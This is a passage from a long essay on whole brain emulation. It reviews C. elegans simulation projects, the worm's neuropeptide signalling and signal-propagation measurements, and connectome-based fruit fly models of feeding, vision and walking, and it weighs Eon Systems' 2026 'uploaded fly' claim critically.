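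OpenWorm still exists, and its volunteers were adding models of cells and ion channels in 2024. It has produced a body simulator, databases and shared software that other researchers can use, but no simulated worm whose behaviour comes from realistic neurons.

### The robot that news sites called an upload

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, another of OpenWorm's co-founders, connected a model of the worm's wiring to a robot. The news site Science Alert reported that scientists had uploaded a roundworm's mind to a computer. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had been following worm simulation, replied with a post called *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014).

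Each neuron in the robot's program added up its inputs and fired if the total passed a threshold. As far as Kaufman could tell, Busbice had given every excitatory connection a strength of +1 and every inhibitory one −1. The robot did some things that worms do. But its connection strengths never changed, so it could not learn, and none of them came from measurements of a worm. Lifelike movement is a weak test of a brain model, since researchers have used the worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body.

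Kaufman suggested a better test, in which researchers train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responds as its original did, the scan has captured something the animal learned. The simulated worms should also be able to learn new responses. No project has come close to passing this test, although it is much easier than the human equivalent.

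### What the diagram left out

David Dalrymple, who started his own worm project at MIT in 2011, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left, in his replies to Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elegans* (2011). The team that simulated the 6502 chip had the symbols as well as the wires.

The first thing missing from the worm's wiring diagram is the sign of each synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers can often guess the sign from the chemical a neuron releases, and *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) maps these chemicals across the nervous system. The guess can still be wrong, because the effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors. Acetylcholine excites many neurons, for example, but it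 inhibits the worm neuron OLL by opening a channel that lets in chloride. Some neurons also send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate but excites it overall because it also releases a neuropeptide.

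The wiring diagram also lacks the strengths of the synapses. A modeller can count the synapses between two neurons and assume that more synapses means a stronger connection, but the count is only a rough guide.

Modellers also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. In most worm neurons, the voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of in the brief spikes typical of human neurons, and the signals they pass on vary with it. Busbice's all-or-nothing rule was therefore a poor match for the animal. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses a more suitable model in which each neuron's voltage changes continuously. This model still treats a neuron as a single electrical unit, although some worm neurons can carry separate signals in different parts of the cell.

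Finally, the diagram leaves out neuropeptides and other chemicals that act outside synapses, as they do in the crab's stomach circuit. Until recently nobody knew how much these signals mattered across a whole nervous system.

### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues at Princeton measured directly how signals spread through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons become active under a pulse of light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, a sign of activity. Coloured markers showed which neuron was which. The researchers held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse at a single neuron and recorded how the others responded.

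They did this in 113 worms and obtained data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs were too variable to classify.

The results often did not match the wiring diagram. As expected, neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other than neurons without one. But many directly connected pairs showed no functional connection, and some pairs that should barely have interacted, based on their wiring, showed large responses.

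A signal can also reach a neuron through intermediaries, so comparing the responses directly with synapse counts would have been unfair. The researchers instead built a model from the connectome that included every route. They used gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each model neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so the model did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair.

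One possible explanation is that the wiring diagram was correct but the strengths and signs assigned to its connections were wrong. To check this, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without allowing any connection that was absent from the anatomy. Agreement improved but was still poor. This makes it less likely that better synapse values alone would fix a connectome model, although the fitting relied on simplifying assumptions and a more realistic model might do better.

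The researchers then looked for signals outside the wiring. They repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms whose neurons could not properly release neuropeptides and similar chemicals. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs, one neuron influenced the other in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that those pairs communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

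The neuron RID is a clear case. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the anatomical model predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron called URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in mutants. They also have receptors for the neuropeptides that RID produces.

Randi and colleagues found that the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the anatomy did. Raw synapse counts did badly, the connectome model did better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best. The simulation did especially well when the researchers drove the activity of six neurons they had selected because those gave the best match.

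The added genes slowed these worms to 0.03 millimetres per second or less when they were free to crawl, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the researchers acknowledge that signals may also spread differently in them. The experiment stimulated only one neuron at a time, so it would miss any effect that two inputs have together but neither has alone. The same stimulation often produced a response in one trial and none in the next, or a response of the opposite sign, presumably because the worm's internal state had changed. An emulation would need to reproduce those changes as well as the average response.

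### The network of neuropeptides

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues asked how large the network of neuropeptide signals might be. Laboratory tests had already shown which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and gene-expression data showed which neurons make each neuropeptide and receptor. For each of 92 neuropeptide-receptor pairs, the researchers drew a link from one neuron to another if the first makes the neuropeptide, the second has the receptor, and both extend into the same bundle of nerve fibres.

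The resulting network has roughly 31,000 links between neurons, or 34% of all possible links, compared with roughly 2,300, or 2.5%, for the synaptic network. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs linked by neuropeptides also have a chemical synapse. When the researchers allowed signals to travel further, between different bundles in the same region of the body, the share of possible links rose to 44%.

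The worm depends on some of these hidden links. It dies without a pair of neurons called CAN. These neurons have no chemical synapses, so they look almost isolated in the wiring diagram, but they have many links to the rest of the nervous system through neuropeptides.

This network is a map of possible signals inferred from chemistry and gene expression, and many of the links may be weak or rarely active. But the researchers used strict thresholds, and some neuropeptide receptors still have no known partner, so the real network may be denser.

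It is hard to say how far this applies to larger brains. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely neuropeptide receptors, similar to the number in humans, and most neurons in the mouse cortex seem to make several neuropeptides. But these signals travel by diffusion, which works best over short distances. Randi and colleagues point out that neuropeptides may act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of the brain in a mammal. The worm could therefore be a misleadingly difficult case in this respect, despite being the smallest.

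### Worm models since 2024

The most ambitious recent model is BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team including Zhao and Lei Ma published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, as Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center reports in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It connects a simulated nervous system to a soft body in a simulated environment. The model is a closed loop: the nervous system moves the body, the movement changes what the worm senses, and the new sensations change the nervous system's activity. The 2018 version of OpenWorm lacked this feedback from body to nervous system. With the feedback, the virtual worm can zigzag towards an attractive source, much as real worms do.

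The modellers built the model from the connectome, the shapes of the neurons, physiological recordings and the mechanics of the muscles. The review *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) describes constraints of this kind as what makes such a simulation biologically authentic. But a model's match to the data used to build it shows only that the fitting worked. The zigzag path is more interesting because it requires the brain, body and environment to work together. Still, the modellers knew about this behaviour in advance, so the model reproduced it rather than predicted it. A harder test would be to silence a neuron in the model, record what the virtual worm does, and only then try the same thing in a real worm.

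Other recent models include more of the wiring or have been tested more directly. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, software that combines the complete connectome with seven modules for processes such as neural activity, muscle contraction and feedback from the body's posture. The virtual worm crawls forwards or backwards when its neurons are stimulated appropriately or when an outside force pushes it. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) uses the same approach to find the pathways that lead from sensation to movement.

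*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. The modellers stimulated these neurons one at a time in simulation and compared the responses with those Randi and colleagues had measured. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settled at higher activity than its reversal neurons, which agrees with other evidence that the worm's network favours forward movement. Comparing responses to stimulation is the right kind of test for an emulation because it checks causes inside the nervous system as well as the resulting movement. But the model covers only a small core of the network.

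*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, published by another group in October 2026, uses a chip designed to run networks of artificial neurons efficiently. Faster hardware will help with large brains, but computing power has not been the obstacle to simulating the worm. None of these models reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour from measured properties of its neurons, and none has passed anything like Kaufman's test of learned responses.

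### Why it has taken so long

Sceptics take the worm's history as evidence that emulation is much harder than its supporters assume. In his 2011 post, Kaufman found three attempts at a complete simulation, all abandoned, and concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. His rough calculation, given later in the comments, assumed that the worm would take 35 years in total, that a human would require 100 times as much discovery and innovation, and that early success would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. That gives 35 × 100 ÷ 10 = 350 years, though he added that the error bars were very wide.

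Progress was slower than the optimists forecast. In a reply to Kaufman's post, Dalrymple said he expected to finish the worm in two or three years. He put the probability of a complete functional simulation at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. Both dates passed without one, and he abandoned his own project, Nemaload, within about two years of starting it. Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal, according to *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), another sceptical LessWrong post.

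The people who worked on these projects mostly blame missing data and a lack of money. Larson argued in 2011 that methods for finding the signs of the worm's synapses already existed, but that government agencies had little interest in funding their use. Dalrymple had planned to stimulate neurons with light and record the results, much as the Princeton group eventually did, and later wrote that a million dollars of seed money would have kept him working on the project. OpenWorm raised $121,000 from the public in 2014, whereas the European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a human brain, secured about a billion euros in 2013.

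The Asterisk essay, whose author is working on a worm simulation, puts more weight on the tools, arguing that the early projects failed because they started too soon. For decades, the only way to learn a neuron's electrical properties was to attach a tiny electrode to it, and an experimenter could do this with only about three neurons at once. Between 2013 and 2015, other laboratories developed much better calcium indicators and microscopes fast enough to follow activity throughout the worm's nervous system.

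Good evidence supports this explanation. None of the projects before 2023 had systematic measurements of how the worm's neurons affect one another, so we can't infer from their failure whether a model built on such measurements would work. Kaufman counts 25 years with the wiring diagram as 25 years of work on emulation, but for most of that time hardly anyone was collecting the necessary data. One commenter compared this reasoning to judging the Human Genome Project by its slow start, before better methods sped it up.

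But the lack of funding doesn't explain everything. Dalrymple knew in 2011 that the connectome was inadequate and which experiments he wanted to do, and he was still far too confident. Later measurements also showed that the problem was harder than filling in the strengths of known synapses, because the wiring diagram had left out many of the routes that signals take. So the sceptics have a strong case that people underestimated the task, but a much weaker one for any specific estimate of how many centuries it will take. The history also raises another problem for the backstop argument. If the worm wasn't emulated because nobody would pay a million dollars for it, then a feasible emulation can go unbuilt for a long time because too few people want it.

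### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues, a group of 37 researchers, propose to collect the missing data systematically. The group includes Konrad Kording, who helped test neuroscience methods on the 6502 chip. In their view, "Data was the limiting factor all along." They want to find an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell, a rule that predicts the cell's activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it, whether through synapses or neuropeptides. Combined and connected to a simulated body, these rules would form a model of the whole animal.

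Their plan begins with worms in which a random few neurons respond to light. If each of the 302 neurons has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive, the average worm will have two that are, and 10 to 15% of worms will have none and can serve as controls. An automated system would line up ten paralysed worms under a microscope, flash a light and record every neuron about ten times a second. Software would then identify each neuron by its colour markers. Across many worms, the random combinations would show how pairs of neurons act together, which Randi and colleagues could not measure.

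The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons to test. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup running continuously could process 50,000 worms a year, enough to densely sample the inputs to every neuron. Their statistical estimate of the minimum is much lower, at 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. The paper misprints the total as 250 days, and its main text gives no budget. The minimum estimate relies on simplified equations, and the researchers describe it as very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are.

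They also tested the idea on an artificial network of 100 neurons. Recording for longer improved their predictions a little, while stimulating neurons during the recording improved them greatly. This supports their argument that watching a brain is a poor substitute for intervening in it, since two neurons may be active together only because a third drives both. But the artificial network followed simple linear rules, which made it much easier to predict than a worm.

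Most of the equipment exists, but no one has yet run the full experiment. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a more recent call for the same kind of project, says that existing datasets are too small to model the whole worm and come from different animals. It recommends stimulating and recording each worm's neurons, then mapping the same worm's wiring and molecules after it dies. Researchers could then see which physical features of a neuron go with which kinds of response.

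Haspel and colleagues would count the project a success if a group of simulated worms, varied to reflect individual differences, reacted to any stimulus as a group of real worms does. The required behaviours include crawling, feeding, egg-laying and mating, but not learning, which takes too long to capture in recordings that last minutes. A model could therefore meet their standard and still lack the plasticity that the backstop argument depends on.

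The method also won't transfer directly to people. A neuron in the human cortex has around 10,000 inputs, and Haspel and colleagues say that working out its input-output function by stimulation seems infeasible. They hope instead that researchers can learn from the worm how to predict neurons' behavior from a connectome labelled with the important molecules, which technicians could make from a dead brain. The scan-and-run plan for humans depends on such predictions, and the worm is small enough for researchers to check every one against the living animal.

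## What the fruit fly's wiring predicts about its behaviour

Haspel and colleagues hope to predict how neurons behave from a map of a dead brain, and fruit fly researchers have already done a rough version of this. Since 2024 they have built models from the fly's connectome, with few other inputs, that correctly predicted which neurons make a fly feed, groom or move its legs. This is the best evidence so far that much of an animal's behaviour can be predicted from its wiring, and the fly has roughly 500 times as many neurons as the worm.

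### Maps of the brain and nerve cord

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain came from FlyWire, a project in which software traced the neurons through electron microscope images and people corrected its mistakes. The 2024 version covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in one female. The map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. The project's main paper, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, says that a connectome should arguably include the cord.

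Two maps from 2026 include the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June, maps a female with about 160,000 neurons. Its 155 proofreaders spent nearly 39 person-years on it, but only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, maps a male with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

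### A brain made of identical neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known fly model, which simulates all 127,400 neurons in an early release of the FlyWire map. The model treats each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. This is level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the least detailed level that participants in the 2007 workshop thought might be enough for whole brain emulation.

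Two equations describe each neuron. Its voltage is *v*, and *g* is the combined input from its synapses:

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

*V* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). In the first equation, *v* returns to *V* over a timescale *T* of 20 milliseconds when there is no input. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps by an amount *w* after a short delay, then fades over a timescale *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

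The model uses the wiring to calculate *w*, the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 mV, times +1 if the connection is excitatory or −1 if it is inhibitory. The signs come from software that uses the microscope images to predict which chemical transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output synapses seem to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin, whose real effects are more complicated.

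Shiu and colleagues took most of the constants from earlier recordings and models of flies and used the same values for every neuron. They set only one by hand, the 0.275 mV per synapse, so that a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second.

To see how this works, suppose that an excitatory neuron makes 100 synapses onto a neuron at rest. One spike raises *g* by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. The voltage responds slowly while *g* fades quickly, so the voltage rises by much less than that. Solving the equations gives a rise after *t* milliseconds of

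*27.5 × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3*,

which peaks at about 4.3 mV after nine milliseconds. The neuron gets to −47.7 mV, misses the threshold and drifts back. If a second spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, it adds to what is left, and the neuron fires about three milliseconds later. Now suppose an inhibitory neuron with 40 synapses fires so that its signal arrives with the second spike. It takes 11 mV off *g*, the voltage peaks near −45.8 mV, and the neuron stays silent. Whether a neuron fires therefore depends on the number of synapses, their signs and the timing of the spikes. A connectome supplies the first, the software guesses the second, and the simulation works out the third.

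### Feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding as their main test because the FlyWire map contains the whole pathway, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar neurons activates MN9 more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food.

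Some of this result was built in, since the researchers had tuned the synapse strength so that sugar would activate MN9. To check whether the wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the connection weights and reran the model. MN9 responded in every simulation with the real wiring but in only one of 100 with shuffled wiring. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring because the synapse strength was tuned on it, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

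The researchers then stimulated and silenced the model's neurons one at a time and compared the results with those from living flies. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9. It did less well at predicting which neurons are necessary for feeding, identifying three of the five found in experiments.

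Those answers were known in advance, so the model's new predictions are more impressive. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light in real flies and found both effects. The model also identified six types of neuron that flies should need to respond to water. When the researchers silenced each type, flies responded less to water in five of the six cases.

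Antennal grooming, which uses a separate circuit, was a second test. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons there set off a cleaning movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell, aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1, although nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly. Someone tracing only the direct connections would probably have expected both groups to activate aBN1, which is a good argument for running the whole network.

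### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. Most of the predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether activating it moves the proboscis. The researchers say that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Some accounts give the figure as 95%, which probably comes from one part of the study. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. So the model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%.

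That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 neuron types moved the proboscis. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is fairer to say that the model found 10 of the 14, with one false alarm. Outside this experiment, 84% of the model's predictions were correct, or about 49 out of 58. That is still a very good result for a model that treats every neuron as working the same way.

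The score also didn't depend on getting the hand-set synapse strength exactly right. Accuracy was 85% with synapses 30% weaker and 88% with synapses 30% stronger, though the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Whether synapses excite or inhibit mattered more. When the researchers assumed that glutamate excites instead of inhibits, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

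The failures have plausible causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In a real brain, many neurons fire without being prompted, and one neuron can activate another by shutting off a third that was suppressing it. This may be why the model failed to predict that a neuron called Phantom, which it classes as inhibitory, triggers feeding. Another neuron the model missed, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the fly behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

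### Training a model to see motion

The feeding model works without any training, but *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) trained its model on a task to find the missing parameters. The model covered 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The connectome determined which neurons connect and the relative strengths of connections between the same two types, and gene expression data determined whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The model assumed that all neurons of a type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown parameters, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

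The researchers then used standard deep learning methods to adjust the 734 numbers until the network could identify how things were moving in video clips. They used no recordings of real neurons in the training. They trained 50 versions, which gave different results, and compared the best ten with the findings of 26 earlier studies.

Some visual neurons respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across the versions of the model was correct for all 32 cell types whose response was known from experiments. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, called T4 and T5, which come in four subtypes that each respond to one direction. Some predictions were wrong, including the response of an input neuron called Tm4.

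The model needed both the wiring and the training to predict neural activity well. With the full wiring but random parameters, it still predicted responses to light and dark correctly but did badly on the direction of motion. A trained network given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring of individual neurons, predicted neural activity poorly.

Even with both, the answer wasn't unique. For one subtype of T4, the 50 versions fell into three groups. One group preferred upward motion, as the real neuron does, another preferred downward motion, and the third had no preference. The correct group did best at the task, but its average error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group that preferred downward motion. One measurement from a real T4 neuron would have been enough to identify the correct group, and also the right behaviour for two other cell types that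 feed into T4.

This method also supports the backstop argument less than it seems to. Emulation was attractive because nobody would need to know what a circuit is for, but Lappalainen and colleagues had to choose a task. They could do so because decades of research had shown that this circuit detects motion. For most of the human brain, nobody could specify the task with similar confidence.

### A circuit for walking

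In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used neither training nor a single set of standard values. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input, like the one in the crab's stomach. Biologists had long believed that such circuits drive walking, since many animals can walk without signals from the brain, but nobody had identified a walking circuit of this kind in any animal.

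The researchers simulated the 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs. Each neuron has four unmeasured properties: how strongly it responds to input, its threshold, its maximum firing rate and how quickly it reacts. That makes 18,416 unknown numbers. The researchers ran the simulation many times, each time drawing all of these numbers at random from plausible ranges. If a result kept appearing, it probably came from the wiring.

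In their model, Pugliese and colleagues applied a steady input to each of 933 excitatory neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Only 37 reliably produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which other researchers had already shown can make a headless fly walk. Another was DNb08, whose function nobody had studied. When the team activated DNb08 with light in headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically, like those of an insect feeling for the ground. The model also predicted that driving DNg100 harder would speed up the rhythm, and headless flies did step faster under the strongest light than under the weakest.

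To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers removed neurons from the model one by one, keeping only the necessary ones. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second, which excites the third, an inhibitory neuron that silences the other two. Without their input, the inhibitory neuron also goes quiet, and the cycle starts again. The two excitatory neurons also appeared in a female fly's nerve cord, with a different inhibitory neuron and one extra excitatory neuron.

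The crab's AB neuron can burst on its own. Pugliese and colleagues gave none of their model neurons this ability, and the model still produced a rhythm. This shows that the fly's wiring is enough to produce a rhythm, but real fly neurons may still burst on their own, and only electrical recordings can show whether they do. No one had yet silenced the two excitatory neurons in a living fly, because the necessary genetic lines did not exist.

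A second team, led by Salil Bidaye, traced connections from neurons that control walking and stopping and found a five-neuron circuit, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). Only one of the five belongs to the three-neuron circuit, though two appear in a larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08. Bidaye's team also found connections through which the two sides inhibit each other, which could explain how the left and right legs alternate. The simulation did not reproduce this alternation, and some muscles that a walking fly probably needs stayed inactive or had no rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues suspect that a walking fly also relies on feedback from its legs, and admit that a rhythm in the motor neurons is a "quite permissive" criterion for success.

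The next step is to add feedback from the body. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that in November 2026 Mason McGill, a co-author of the visual model, presented work that connects a map of the nerve cord to a digital fly body. His team connected each of the 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When the digital fly turned left or right, a group of neurons running down from the brain showed activity similar to that in living flies, and activating these neurons in the model made the fly turn. Other laboratories were still waiting for the team to release the model.

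### What the models leave out

The feeding and grooming model has no spontaneous activity, hunger, arousal or hormones. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. It leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, which the microscope images don't show. It also treats each neuron as a single point, although a real neuron's branches can process signals separately before combining them. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), about a virtual fly that uses this model, lists much the same limitations. The visual and walking models also leave out most of these things.

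These omissions mattered little in the feeding tests partly because the experimenters controlled the fly's state. Before testing responses to water, for example, they dried the flies out for three hours. In the model, they made the water-sensing neurons fire at a chosen rate, in effect assuming a thirsty fly. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests this is a reasonable shortcut, because hunger and thirst act mainly on the taste neurons and a few cells just after them. But the model can't get thirsty, and it would respond to water the same way all day. The review *Connectomes* describes such simulations as a twin of the wiring "in a single state" rather than of the living brain.

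So far the fly models support only the narrow claim that, at level 4, much of the detail inside neurons makes little difference to certain quick, inborn responses. This is still evidence for scale separation that nobody had when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap.

### Why the fly has gone better than the worm

The worm's wiring poorly predicted how signals spread through its head, so the better predictions from the fly's wiring need an explanation. Many fly neurons fire spikes and most worm neurons don't, but this can't be the main reason, because the fly visual model predicted well using neurons that don't spike. It leaves out spikes because many cells in that part of the real fly don't fire them. Spiking might still help elsewhere in the fly, since a threshold removes small errors, as it does in the 6502 chip, and a crude neuron model might then distort the predictions less.

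Better information about signs is a stronger candidate. Shiu and colleagues showed that their results depend heavily on the sign of glutamate, and Lappalainen and colleagues found that their model needed the signs to predict responses to light and dark correctly. But the fly's signs are also guesses, and glutamate sometimes excites fly neurons. Good signs are necessary, but they would not have fixed the worm model, which did badly even when Randi and colleagues fitted the signs to their own data.

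Fly researchers can also buy or breed flies in which light controls a single type of neuron. Shiu and colleagues used such flies to check 106 types in one experiment. These excellent genetic tools explain why so many predictions have been confirmed, but they can't make the predictions true. Worm researchers can stimulate one neuron at a time too.

Signals outside the wiring probably account for part of the difference. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to fail in circuits that rely heavily on such signals, and they cite the worm results as a warning. Nobody has measured whether the fly relies on these signals less than the worm does overall. The circuits in these studies may be ones where the signals matter little.

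That points to the choice of circuits, which is probably the biggest reason. Feeding and grooming follow short paths from a known sense to a known movement. In the June 2026 map, the strongest influences on the neurons that control a body part generally come from sensory neurons in the same part, which suggests why wiring might predict these behaviours well. Brain regions for learning and navigation have weaker effects on movement, and nobody has shown that a model of this kind can predict what they do. The map's measure of influence comes from wiring alone, and the researchers warn that it is no substitute for experiments.

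Walking is a partial exception, because the wiring between DNg100 and the legs is dense and full of loops. Pugliese and colleagues got rhythms from the fly's wiring by drawing neuron properties at random. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer, 2018) tested whether a worm's wiring could also produce a rhythm for crawling, but used an evolutionary algorithm to search for neuron properties that would match the real animal. The fly's wiring may therefore determine more of the rhythm, but matching features of a worm's neural activity is also harder than producing any regular rhythm.

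The tests differ as much as the circuits do. Randi and colleagues tested pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head, most of them with no known joint function, and asked how well the wiring predicted the size of each response. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about neurons in two well-studied circuits. The worm would also look easy to predict on yes-or-no questions, because only 6% of its pairs showed a reliable response, so answering "no" every time would match about 94% of the results. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* notes that mismatches between wiring and measured activity have turned up in flies too. A fair comparison of the two animals would require repeating the Princeton worm experiment in a fly, stimulating neurons all over the brain and measuring how strongly the others respond.

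## The virtual fly of 2026 and how to test an emulation

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems gave the feeding and grooming model a simulated body. Eon's video shows a virtual fly walking over sand towards banana slices, stopping to clean itself when dust builds up, and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal". Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

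A true upload of a fly would be excellent evidence for the backstop argument. The virtual fly is much weaker evidence, because the realistic movement in the video comes from software that researchers had already trained to imitate flies.

Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". This appears to be the share of Shiu and colleagues' mostly yes-or-no predictions that matched experiments. Their model had no body, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

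### How the virtual fly works

Eon Systems explained the design in a technical post two days after the announcement. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine calculates how it moves and what it touches. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time.

Each cycle starts with a stimulus to the body. If a leg or the proboscis touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust activates the touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, passing spikes through the wiring from the FlyWire map.

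Next, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Among them, DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and a separate group triggers grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers eating. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

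The controllers generate most of the walking movement. Eon's model has no nerve cord to coordinate the six legs, because the FlyWire map leaves it out. Eon used slightly modified versions of existing NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk. The company compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine.

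Eon also connected Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, says this model produced the flickering brain activity shown beside the fly. Viewers could easily have assumed that this activity made the fly move.

### What the connectome contributed

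The connectome supplies the path from a sensation to a command. The signal from dust on the antennae reaches the grooming neurons through the fly's own wiring, as it did in the original model without a body, rather than through a rule someone wrote. The feeding result is partly built in, because Shiu and colleagues tuned their model to produce it.

Eon's team chose other important values by hand. They decided how strongly each event should stimulate the sensory neurons and how much a given firing rate should change the fly's speed or direction. With different values, the same brain model could produce a different path across the sand.

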